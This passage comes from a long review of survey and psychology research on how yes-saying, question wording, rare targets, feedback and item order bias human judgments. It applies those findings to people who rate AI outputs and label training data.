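A consistent rater agrees with exactly one statement in each pair, or ten statements across the ten pairs. This rater agreed 13 times, 9 times with the first statement and 4 times with the second. The acquiescence score is the surplus divided by the number of pairs, (13 − 10)/10 = 0.3. A rater who agreed with everything would score 1, and one who rejected everything would score −1. Someone who agreed with both statements on some answers and rejected both on others could score 0, so it helps to count the two kinds of contradiction separately.

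From the first statement alone, the company would conclude that 90% of the answers were free of errors. From the second, it would conclude that 60% were, since the rater disagreed with that statement six times. The average is 75%, fairly close to the true 80%. A balanced set of questions cancels yes-saying because the habit raises the figure under one wording and lowers it by the same amount under the other. Hill and Roberts base their correction on this idea and warn that the correction assumes, without a test, that the habit is equally strong under both wordings.

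The company still can't tell from the average which answers to repair. The rater contradicted themselves on three answers, two correct and one flawed, and nothing in their replies distinguishes the flawed one from the others. The company knows only that it should ask somebody else about all three. A score of 0 also doesn't mean that a rater is accurate. A rater who overlooks a wrong date will give consistent but wrong replies, agreeing that there is no error and disagreeing that there is one.

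Averaging the results from the two wordings also becomes misleading when flaws are rare. Suppose that 5% of outputs are flawed, and that raters say yes without thinking to 15% of all questions and judge the rest correctly. If the statement is "This answer contains no factual error", they will report errors in 4.25% of outputs. If it is "This answer contains a factual error", they will report errors in 19.25%. The average is 11.75%, which is more than twice the true rate and much further from it than the result from the first wording alone. Each thoughtless yes counts as half an error in the average, which distorts the result little when opinion is evenly divided but a lot when the true rate is close to zero.

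In this example, the company could do better by using the difference between 19.25% and 4.25%. That difference, 15 percentage points, is the share of thoughtless answers, and dividing 4.25% by the remaining 85% gives the correct 5%. This works only because the example assumes that thoughtless people always say yes and thoughtful people never make mistakes.

If both statements appear together, the rater will make the two answers consistent. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need at least 20 minutes of other questions to forget an earlier answer, and the surveys they analysed left about an hour. Asking everything twice also doubles the cost. A cheaper plan is to pair each output with only one of the two statements, chosen at random. Over many outputs, this shows how much a rater's verdicts shift with the wording, but it can't identify the outputs on which the rater would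 have contradicted themselves.

### Misreading the reversed question

The main objection to reversed questions is that people misread them, especially when they contain a negation. To reject "This answer contains no factual error", a rater has to disagree that an error is absent, and a tired rater may not notice the "no".

Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing Three Sources of Misresponse to Reversed Likert Items*, studied why people give the same answer to a statement and its reversal. They compared inattention, acquiescence and the difficulty of checking a statement against one's beliefs, and found evidence mainly for the last. If they are right, some apparent yes-saying comes from raters who try but fail to work out which answer expresses their view.

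Misreading can also hide yes-saying. Suppose a rater judges 100 outputs, 5 of them flawed, and their only mistake is to overlook the "no" one time in ten. They will reject both statements on 9 or 10 of the correct outputs. Their acquiescence score will be about −0.09, which makes them look like a mild nay-sayer. If they also had a yes-saying habit of the same size, the two effects would cancel out and the habit would go unnoticed.

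Reversed questions can cause a different problem in longer questionnaires, such as one that asks users to agree or disagree with four favourable and four unfavourable statements about a chatbot. Analysts often apply factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. People who misread one unfavourable statement tend to misread others, so the answers to those four will rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to the chatbot. The analyst may then report that "merit" and "lack of faults" are two separate qualities, when the second is partly a product of the wording.

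These are reasons to write reversed questions carefully, not necessarily to give them up. *Misresponse to Reversed and Negated Items in Surveys* (Weijters and Baumgartner, 2012) distinguishes reversal, which changes the meaning, from negation, which is a matter of grammar. A question can have either one without the other. In the example above, "This answer contains no factual error" is negated, but it is the favourable statement. A question can also be reversed without using "no" or "not". For any answer that makes factual claims, "Every factual claim in this answer is correct" is the exact opposite of "At least one factual claim in this answer is wrong".

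Switching the wording back and forth can itself cause errors, because a rater who has just learned that yes means "accept" can press the wrong button when it means "reject". At a permission prompt, such an error could run a harmful command, so it would be safer to try reversed prompts in a test environment where nothing real can be deleted.

### Asking for the quality directly

Another remedy is to replace the statement with an item-specific question, one whose answers are degrees of the quality being measured. For example, researchers ask "How would you rate your health?" and offer a scale from excellent to bad, instead of asking whether people agree that their health is excellent. According to *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015), survey designers often propose this solution, and the American National Election Study adopted it.

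Earlier comparisons of the two formats had given mixed results. Saris and colleagues tested them on large samples in the European Social Survey, where each person answered the same questions in two formats. They used the pattern of correlations to estimate the "quality" of each question, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion. Quality is the product of reliability, which falls when answers contain random error, and validity, which falls when the format itself pushes a person's answers in the same direction.

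In one experiment, people in 14 countries answered questions about doctors. The direct version asked how often something happens, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". The other two versions asked people to agree or disagree that doctors "usually" or "rarely" do it. The average quality was:

| What doctors do | Direct question | Agree/disagree, "usually" | Agree/disagree, "rarely" |
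|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Discuss a treatment before deciding | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

On the last two topics, the direct question was about twice as good as the better agree/disagree version. It did badly on the first topic, probably because patients don't know what their doctors keep from them. People who have no basis for an opinion can't give one in any question format, and the same must hold for raters who lack the knowledge to check an output.

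In a second experiment, workers in ten countries answered questions about how varied, secure and safe their jobs were. Average quality was about 0.8 for direct questions with four answer options and about 0.6 for statements that people rated from "not at all true" to "very true". Belgium was an exception, with 0.88 to 0.92 for the statements and 0.49 to 0.52 for the direct questions. In a later experiment on immigration, the direct questions again had higher quality on average.

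Acquiescence may not explain all of this. A habit of agreeing should lower validity, because it pushes a person's answers to several statements the same way. Validity was much lower for the agree/disagree questions about doctors and immigration. In the experiment on jobs, however, validity was close to 1 in every format, and the whole difference came from reliability. The direct questions there may have been more reliable because they were easier to answer. People asked whether they agree that their job is secure have to decide how secure it is and then convert that into a degree of truth or agreement. The direct question removes the second step.

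For AI outputs, "The response follows the user's instructions: agree or disagree?" could become "How much of what the user asked for does the response do?", with answers from "none of it" to "all of it". "This answer contains no factual error" could become "How many factual errors did you find?" These versions remove the statement to agree with, but a lazy rater can still choose "none" every time. The evidence also comes from opinion surveys, where "quality" means how well an answer reflects what a person thinks. A rater who sincerely believes that the Thirty Years' War ended in 1649 will report that belief accurately on a direct question and still miss the wrong date in a response.

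Breaking a scale into a series of yes/no questions can reintroduce response bias. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey that used such a series to measure family income. One version started at $5,000 and moved up until the respondent said no, and it recorded 37.5% of respondents as having incomes of $15,000 or more. Another started at $25,000 and moved down until the respondent said yes, and the figure was 63.7%. In both versions, people seem to have stopped too early. Asking raters whether an AI output is at least acceptable, then good, then excellent might likewise produce lower ratings than asking in the reverse order.

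### Choosing between two statements

A forced-choice item shows the rater a statement and its reversal together and asks which is true. The rater might have to choose between "Every factual claim in this answer is correct" and "At least one factual claim in this answer is wrong". This differs from the usual comparison of two chatbot answers because the rater is judging the accuracy of a single answer.

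In the General Social Survey experiment on women in politics, 47.0% of people in 1974 took the view that favoured men when asked to agree or disagree with it, compared with 33.1% when asked to choose among alternatives. In 1982 the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%. Yes-saying needn't account for the whole gap of 13 or 14 points, since the second version also made it explicit that people could consider men and women equally suited.

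Both versions showed almost the same change over the eight years, a fall of about nine points. Schuman and Scott note that a researcher would reach the same conclusion about the trend with either question, as long as they used the same one throughout. Similarly, a company that asks its raters the same leading question every month might misjudge how good its chatbot is but still notice that it is improving. The company would be misled if the raters' readiness to say yes changed, for instance because they had grown used to correct answers. It also couldn't compare its figure with that of a competitor who worded the question differently.

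Kalton and Schuman found that adding a token opposite to a question, as in "Do you favour or oppose this?", usually changes answers little, while spelling out the contrary view often changes them a lot. If that carries over to raters, "Is this answer correct or not?" would be hardly better than "Is this answer correct?" Spelling out the contrary view can also introduce new considerations, so that people are no longer answering quite the same question.

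Researchers disagree about how far to rely on forced choice. Cruz and colleagues prefer it to asking for agreement in most cases, and also recommend screening respondents carefully. Hill and Roberts tried a multiple-choice version of their own questions and found no evidence that it was better. They recommend asking both wordings and reporting each result separately before combining them. Respondents may also habitually choose whichever statement comes first, so the order should vary.

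### Evidence from labelling

The experiments so far concern opinions and beliefs. Kern and colleagues instead studied people labelling data, although they labelled tweets, not AI outputs. The study randomly assigned 917 online workers to five versions of a task that used the same 3,000 tweets. In one version, workers saw a single list and ticked "hate speech", "offensive language", both or neither. In another, they answered a separate question about each label. Workers called 51.6% of the tweets offensive with the list and 58.8% with separate questions. For hate speech, the figures were 26.8% and 29.6%.

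Eckman and colleagues see this as a case where survey research improved training data, since separate questions make people consider each label. But a yes meant that the tweet was offensive, so yes-saying would also have produced more "offensive" labels. Without a reversed version, such as "Is this tweet free of offensive language?", the two explanations are hard to separate.

Kern and colleagues also trained models on the labels. Those trained on labels from separate questions detected offensive language somewhat better, scoring 79.2% against 77.2% on a measure that gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets. This result is also inconclusive because the test labels came from all five versions of the task, four of which used separate questions. The model trained on labels from the list was therefore tested mostly on labels from the other format.

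Letting people say that they don't know can reduce guessing. In a survey by Schuman and Presser, 30% of people gave opinions on proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, and an explicit "no opinion" option cut this to 10% or less. Labellers may use such an option much less. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment in which fewer than 3% of labellers chose "don't know" when they could, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. On the better of the two panels that Cruz and colleagues used, the effect of the wording was strongest when "not sure" was available. An "unsure" button may still help to find difficult outputs, but it probably wouldn't do much to prevent yes-saying.

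## Studies of judgments made in sequence, outside AI

Reversed questions can show how readily a person says yes, but not whether earlier items made that person more likely to say it. To test that, researchers have to look at what came before each judgment. Psychologists have done this with clock faces, baggage scans and simulated cockpits, and economists have used records from courts and sports. In some studies, people miss more problems after a stretch with few of them. In others, they start to see problems that aren't there. The result seems to depend largely on whether people find out if their earlier answers were right.

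### Quiet watches and reliable machines

During the Second World War, airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Workload Transition*, a book on how people and teams perform under changing demands. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer jump around a blank clock face and responded whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half-hours. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

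Mackworth's double jumps occurred throughout the two hours, so he measured the effect of time spent watching, not of a long run without signals. Part of the decline in detection may still come from people learning how rare signals are. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley found that detection fell more steeply when people had practised with frequent signals and then met rare ones, as expected if people gradually learn the true rate and raise their criterion. It is hard to say how much sensitivity also falls, because false alarms are so rare.

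Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied a situation closer to that of someone checking an AI. In a flight simulation, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to notice when the system failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose system had constant reliability had become much worse at noticing its failures. They caught about a third of them, while the other group caught about four-fifths.

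The two kinds of automation failed equally often on average, so the gap doesn't come from people learning different error rates. The gap also disappeared when watching the engines was the only task, and people then caught failures very efficiently. If they had missed failures because they expected the machine to work, they should have kept missing them without the other tasks. The result suggests that busy people stopped checking a machine whose performance never seemed to change. If raters behave similarly, they may check a chatbot of steady quality less than one whose quality varies noticeably.

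Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, studied automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both among people doing several tasks at once and among people doing only a simple monitoring task. But people whose only task was to monitor a complex display caught early and late failures equally well.

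A late failure came after both a longer run of correct performance and more time at the screen, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, the exception shows that twenty minutes without a failure did not by itself make people miss the next one when their only work was watching a demanding display.

### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in artificial baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this four-fold rise. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

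People seem to miss rare targets more often mainly because they use a stricter criterion for reporting them. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment in which people searched scans for guns and knives. Misses rose considerably when the share of scans with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, mostly because people demanded more evidence before reporting one. There is also evidence that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, which would reduce sensitivity, but *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that explanation for moving displays.

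The habit of pressing "no" too quickly may also contribute. In one experiment, people caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But Lyu and colleagues note that hasty key presses have not worked as a general explanation.

People are especially likely to miss extremely rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and when one did appear, players found it only 27% of the time.

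People can be more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare, even if targets overall are common. In an experiment from *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, some targets differed from the other items in colour and some in orientation. The overall rate of targets stayed constant, but people missed more of whichever kind was rarer, with no change in false alarms. General drowsiness can't explain this, because it should affect both kinds. If a chatbot often gets dates wrong but invents a court case only once in a thousand answers, its raters could be good at catching the wrong dates and bad at catching the invented case, and the overall error rate would not reveal this.

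These experiments mostly compare long blocks of displays, so they don't show how long a run without a target has to be before misses increase. At a target rate of 1%, an average of 99 displays without a target separate one target from the next. A block therefore combines the effects of many long runs with whatever people learn about the overall rate.

### When people see more problems as problems become rare

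Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a change in the opposite direction. In their first study, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not, while the judgments of students who saw a constant share did not change.

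The effect still appeared when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to stay consistent. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent people made the effect smaller but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

In their last study, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short written research proposals, averaging about 25 words. Some were harmless, such as listing cities one would like to visit, and some were plainly unethical. Others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes it. When the share of unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports that later work by Sean Devine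 and colleagues extended the effect to judgments of women's body weight.

Levari and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity or criterion because they thought questions such as "Is this dot blue?" have no objectively correct answer. Without right answers, they also could not give feedback, which turned out to matter. Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task online with 60 people and analysed data from 51. They counted the bluer half of the range as blue and the rest as not blue. Everyone did the task twice, once with feedback after each dot and once without. Both times, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.

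After the drop, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback, as in the baggage searches, and more if they didn't, as Levari and colleagues had found. Sensitivity hardly changed, so both effects were mainly shifts in the criterion. In a pilot study, the shift with feedback was about twice as large as the opposite shift without it (1.2 against 0.6 standard deviations).

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor different things depending on whether they get feedback. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, so people who are told about their mistakes become more reluctant to say "blue". People who get no feedback notice only that they keep answering "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by saying "blue" more often.

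Lyu's participants lowered their threshold, whereas the simple learning account predicts that even raters without feedback will raise it somewhat. If people who label AI outputs without feedback also lower their threshold, a long run of correct outputs should make them flag doubtful outputs more often.

The reversal does not always occur. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who started without feedback again widened their category when rounded shapes became rare, but those who had just done the task with feedback kept the strict criterion they had learned. In a fingerprint-matching study that Lyu and colleagues cite, examiners who received feedback missed more matches when matches were rare. Without feedback, examiners neither missed more matches nor widened what they counted as a match.

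Sensitivity also fell somewhat in the second experiment. In one condition with feedback, d' dropped from 2.59 to 2.33 when targets became rare. For a rater with a neutral criterion, that drop would raise the miss rate only from about 10% to 12%. But people with feedback also missed some of the most obvious targets, which a stricter criterion for doubtful cases can't easily explain. They answered faster when targets were rare, so some of these misses may have come from rushing.

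### Decisions that reverse after a streak

In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, a 2014 draft of a paper published in 2016, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tend to make the opposite of their previous decision. They studied settings where consecutive cases should be unrelated, or where they could control for any relationship. US asylum courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in the order of filing. After granting asylum, judges were less likely to grant it to the next applicant. The researchers estimated that this tendency changed up to 2% of decisions, though the records don't show which decisions were mistaken.

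In an experiment in India, loan officers judged real applications in random order. The researchers knew the true quality of each loan, so they could identify mistakes. Among officers with moderate approval rates who received flat pay, the bias reversed up to 9% of decisions. Stronger rewards for accuracy made the bias much smaller.

In baseball, an umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone, and a ball if it misses the zone and the batter doesn't swing. Umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike when their previous call had been a strike, after allowing for where the pitch went. The effect doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone, and also after two identical calls in a row.

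Chen and colleagues attribute these reversals to the gambler's fallacy, which should shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. The results fit this explanation, since the bias was stronger when the case was harder to judge and weaker when loan officers spent longer on an application. Quotas are an unlikely explanation, because the previous decision still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the share of recent approvals. Contrast is harder to dismiss. The researchers found little sign of it in the draft, but Chen, Moskowitz and Shue write in the abstract of the 2016 version that the evidence can't completely rule it out.

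The same mechanism would probably do little to reduce how often raters miss rare flaws. In the draft's model, people act as if they were drawing cases from a small urn without putting them back, and the urn refills after every three draws. If 5% of outputs are flawed, the smallest urn that matches this rate holds 20 outputs, one of them flawed. After two correct outputs, the rater's expected chance of a flaw rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 18. For a rater with d' = 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally, the miss rate would fall from 68% to 66%. A longer run of correct outputs would not lower it further, because the urn refills.

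### Scores that follow the previous score, or move away from it

When people give scores instead of yes/no verdicts, a score can shift towards the previous one (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, reported assimilation in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics. After they allowed for the order of appearance, the correlation between successive gymnasts' scores was 0.31. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes a follow-up experiment in which judges showed assimilation when they believed two gymnasts came from the same country and contrast when they believed the countries differed. Damisch and colleagues concluded that people look for further similarities between performers who seem alike and further differences between those who don't.

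The Olympic result is now in doubt. Gymnasts in the 2004 data did not perform in random order, so gymnasts of similar ability could have followed one another. A study of the 2009 world championships did not find the effect. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) then examined 1,434 routines from 18 major tournaments, using only finals in which the order was random. It found no relationship between a gymnast's execution score and the previous gymnast's. These null results do not directly cast doubt on the experiment with nationalities.

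*Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) found contrast in another sport, using 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games. Within rounds, the correlation with the previous score was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of the eight events and about zero in the other two. When the rounds were not separated, the scores seemed to show assimilation, because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and low scores therefore cluster together.

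Some of that contrast may be arithmetic. A round has only eight dives, so after the best one, the rest are worse on average. Even with fair judges, the correlation within a randomly ordered round of eight would average roughly −0.13. The divers also kept the same order in every round, so if a weak pair followed a strong one, it did so in all five or six rounds. The larger correlations still suggest some contrast, but less than the raw figures do.

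Essay marking is a better guide to how people judge text. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) studied 146,727 scores that 88 trained raters gave to English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam, with the essays distributed randomly by computer. Raters gave higher scores when more of their previous nine scores had been high, an effect called assimilation. More experienced raters were less susceptible to it.

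Older experiments on essays had found contrast, meaning that a mediocre essay received a better mark after poor essays than after good ones. Those experiments mostly used untrained people who marked a few essays that researchers had arranged to differ sharply in quality. Professionals marking a long stream of broadly similar essays may work more automatically and stay near the last score. Another study of a large exam found less of this assimilation when more time passed between ratings.

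Chen and colleagues point out that successive decisions will also resemble each other if a person's general leniency changes slowly. An essay rater who is generous in the morning and harsh in the afternoon will give runs of high and low scores even if no score influences the next. Zhao's raters worked for five days, so some of the apparent assimilation could have come from such drift.

These studies measure correlations between scores, not misses and false alarms. Still, if each item shifts a rater's standard for the next, an analyst who pools the results may mistake the shifting standard for lost sensitivity. After a run of excellent AI answers, assimilation would help a flawed answer pass, while contrast would make it stand out. Damisch's experiment suggests that assimilation is more likely when the flawed answer resembles the others, as it often will when one chatbot wrote them all in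 the same style.

### From displays to text and code

An AI answer stays on the screen, unlike a radar blip, so a rater whose mind wanders can reread it. Mackworth's figures therefore probably exaggerate the harm that short lapses of attention do in rating. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between vigilance experiments, which use fleeting signals, and medical screening, where experts look at an image until they choose to move on. Searching for rare targets resembles rating more closely than vigilance tasks do, because the searcher decides when to stop.

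Stopping early may be a bigger problem with text and code than with images. People usually recognise a knife once they look straight at it, but a wrong date or a faulty function can look correct, so raters often have to look up a source or run a test. Skipping that check can save a rater ten minutes, whereas people in Lyu's experiments answered only 19 to 57 milliseconds faster when targets became rare. If raters skip the check, telling them to be stricter won't give them the evidence they're missing.

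The results on feedback suggest that programmers who run AI code may come to miss more faults, as people do in baggage searches, while people who label summaries without feedback may become stricter. But feedback in real work is less complete than in the laboratory. A programmer may discover a bug in code they accepted, but seldom learns that code they rejected was fine. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback after every answer and say that the effects of delayed or incomplete feedback are unknown.

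The widening of categories should matter most for questions of degree, such as whether an answer is rude, harmful or unhelpful. It should matter less for questions of fact. After a run of correct answers, a careful rater will still accept 1648 as the year the Thirty Years' War ended, though the run might change which small slips they consider worth flagging. If a chatbot becomes more polite over a year, its raters may start to flag mildly brusque answers they once would have passed, and the company's figures would then understate the improvement.

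The run lengths in these studies are harder to apply to people who judge AI outputs. People in the dot experiments made hundreds of judgments in a session, whereas someone reviewing long code changes may make twenty in a day, separated by meetings and other work. These interruptions might weaken the influence of earlier items on later judgments. However, a programmer who supervises several AI agents while writing code has much in common with the operators in the flight simulation, who stopped noticing failures only when they had other tasks to do.

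## Question order and item order in labelling data

People who label data answer the same few questions about each item, so the order of the questions and of the items could affect their answers. Most experiments on this predate 2025 and concern people labelling tweets, headlines or translations. Since then, researchers have reanalysed some of the older data, looked for drift in a few new datasets, and compared ways of asking people to judge chatbot answers.

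### Question order in surveys

Schuman, Presser and Ludwig (1981) studied two survey questions about abortion. One asks whether a married woman who doesn't want more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The other asks the same about a woman whose baby has a strong chance of a serious defect. Fewer people say yes to the question about not wanting more children if they have just answered the one about a defect.

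Survey researchers usually explain this by subtraction or contrast. People may subtract the case they have just considered and take the broader question to mean "apart from serious defects". Or the wish for no more children may seem a weaker reason next to a serious defect. Another order effect comes from a norm of even-handedness, which makes people who have just granted something to one side feel they should grant it to the other. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* tested both effects on 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries, and found each effect in the countries that met the theoretical conditions for it.

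The answers to some pairs of questions move closer together when one question follows the other, and the answers to other pairs move apart. Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, added two more patterns. In an additive effect, each question gets more favourable answers when it comes second, and in a subtractive effect each gets less favourable ones.

The same things could happen when a rater answers several questions about one chatbot reply. A rater who has just marked a reply as rude may take "Is it harmful?" to mean harmful in some way other than rudeness, and say no. If the harm question had come first, the same rater might have counted the rudeness as harm.

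### Two questions about the same tweet

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested whether the layout of a labelling task changes the labels. In the experiment, 1,007 online workers labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Some chose from a single list, while others answered two yes/no questions on separate screens. Kern and colleagues report the resulting shares, and the last column below is simply what remains:

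| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) report in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* a change of five to seven percentage points between one screen and two, but the individual differences range from 2.0 to 6.2 points. For hate speech, the two question orders differ by 7.3 points.

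Question order may not fully explain the difference between the two layouts. According to *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a set of slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), workers who got the hate speech question first saw the offensive language question only if they answered no. Workers who got the offensive language question first saw the hate speech question only if they answered yes. A worker who wanted to finish quickly would therefore say "hate speech" too often in the first layout and "not offensive" too often in the second, and the shares of these answers moved in those directions.

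The later experiment by Kern and colleagues, with 3,000 tweets, removes this incentive. All four of its two-question designs asked both questions about every tweet, so no answer saved any work. The table also gives the accuracy of models trained on each set of labels:

| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
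| Both labels in one list | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Each tweet: hate, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

When workers answered both questions about a tweet before moving on, swapping the order changed the share of hate speech by 1.4 points and the share of offensive language by 0.3. Both shifts are much smaller than the 7.3 points in the 2022 experiment, which suggests that much of the earlier effect came from workers avoiding a second question. The two experiments used different tweets, so the comparison is rough.

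The order mattered more when workers went through all their tweets for one label before starting again for the other. Workers called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that label came first and 54.4% when it came second. Kern and colleagues suspect that people were tired or bored by the second round, but the drop could also have happened because workers had already seen every tweet and just judged it for hate speech.

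The models were versions of BERT, an older language model often trained to classify text. Their accuracy varied by 3.0 points for offensive language and 2.3 points for hate speech. The worst hate-speech model came from the design that asked about hate speech after offensive language for each tweet. No design was best for both labels, and models did no better on test labels from their own design than on those from the others. The design seems to have affected how useful the labels were for training, but the models don't seem to have learned different definitions of hate speech.

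Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, compared these human labels with labels from seven large language models. Across the five human designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share labelled hate speech had one of 2.7. The margin of error for offensive language would be about ±1.8 points if it included only sampling error from the 3,000 tweets, and nearly ±7 if it also included the differences between designs.

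The language models varied even more, and not always in the same direction as people. Showing both questions together reduced people's use of the "offensive" label by 6.0 points but increased the models' use of it by 2.7 points. A company therefore can't learn how a new layout will affect its raters by testing it on a language model.

### The position of an item in a batch

Beck and colleagues used the same data in 2024 to test whether people label later tweets differently. The analysis covered 44,550 labels from 908 workers. Each worker saw a batch of 50 tweets, and the researchers modelled the chance of each label as a straight-line function of the tweet's position in the batch.

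The chance of a "hate speech" label fell by 0.057 percentage points with each successive tweet, and the chance of an "offensive" label fell by 0.090 points. By the fiftieth tweet, workers were about 2.8 points less likely to call a tweet hateful and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive than at the start. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of design and label, and neither label became significantly more common in any design.

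Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be the cause, but the data can't show this, because all 15 people who labelled a batch saw the tweets in the same shuffled order. If the more offensive tweets happened to land near the beginning, the line would slope downwards even if nobody's judgment changed.

Random shuffling makes a large imbalance unlikely, but a small one could remain because each position contained only 60 different tweets, one from each batch. The reported standard errors are about what one would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, although each tweet received 15 labels. If half of the variation in "offensive" labels comes from differences between tweets, the real standard error is about √(1 + 14 × 0.5), or 2.8, times as large. The fall of 4.5 points would then have a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so it would barely be statistically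 significant, and the fall of 2.8 points for hate speech would not be significant.

Beck and colleagues found that the fall in "offensive" labels at later positions was almost the same after controlling separately for the worker, the batch and the design. They couldn't control for the tweet itself, since no tweet appeared in more than one position. If the fall came only from shuffling that happened to put offensive tweets early, it should be similar across all five designs, but the estimates ranged from 0.8 to 6.8 points. This variation hints at a real change in the workers, although the estimates for single designs are imprecise.

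Even if the decline was real, workers may not have been getting careless. Nobody had established the correct labels, so the later ones could be better or worse than the earlier ones. More than half of the labels were "offensive", which is far more bad language than most people meet in an ordinary day, and workers may have got used to it. Because so many tweets were labelled offensive, workers hardly ever saw a long run of harmless ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about long runs of correct outputs.

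Newer datasets show no consistent trend. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, two people labelled examples as annoying or not, and saw 80 of them twice without being told. One gave the same label both times to 61 examples and the other to 67, and their changed labels went in each direction about equally often. The first person's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat after the first fifth of the work. The second person's rate rose between two batches labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. Hidden repeats are a better test than a trend line because the item stays the same and only its position changes. Two people are too few to rule out a drift of a few points in other raters.

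Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a decline over a longer period. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for odd cases. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches.

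Abdulmumin and colleagues regard the longer streaks from two of the students as a possible sign of inattentive labelling. But an annotator who assigned the three main labels in random order, in the proportions of the final dataset, would still produce streaks averaging 1.6 labels. A modest rise in the share of neutral or negative tweets could bring that average to 1.8 without any loss of attention.

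The fall in agreement also has a competing explanation. In the later batches, the students often labelled the same tweet many days apart because of university deadlines. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. They were supposed to work independently, but 0.98 is so high that they may sometimes have sat together and talked. How fast they worked made no difference to agreement.

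### The influence of the previous item

A trend over a whole batch could hide larger effects of one item on the next. The 2022 experiment with 20 tweets found some evidence of contrast. Workers labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing a less hateful tweet and 33% of the time after seeing a more hateful one. The 18-point gap is far larger than the trend over 50 tweets, but the researchers had chosen tweets that differed clearly in severity, much as the older essay-marking experiments used essays of very different quality. Neighbouring items in a random stream usually differ less.

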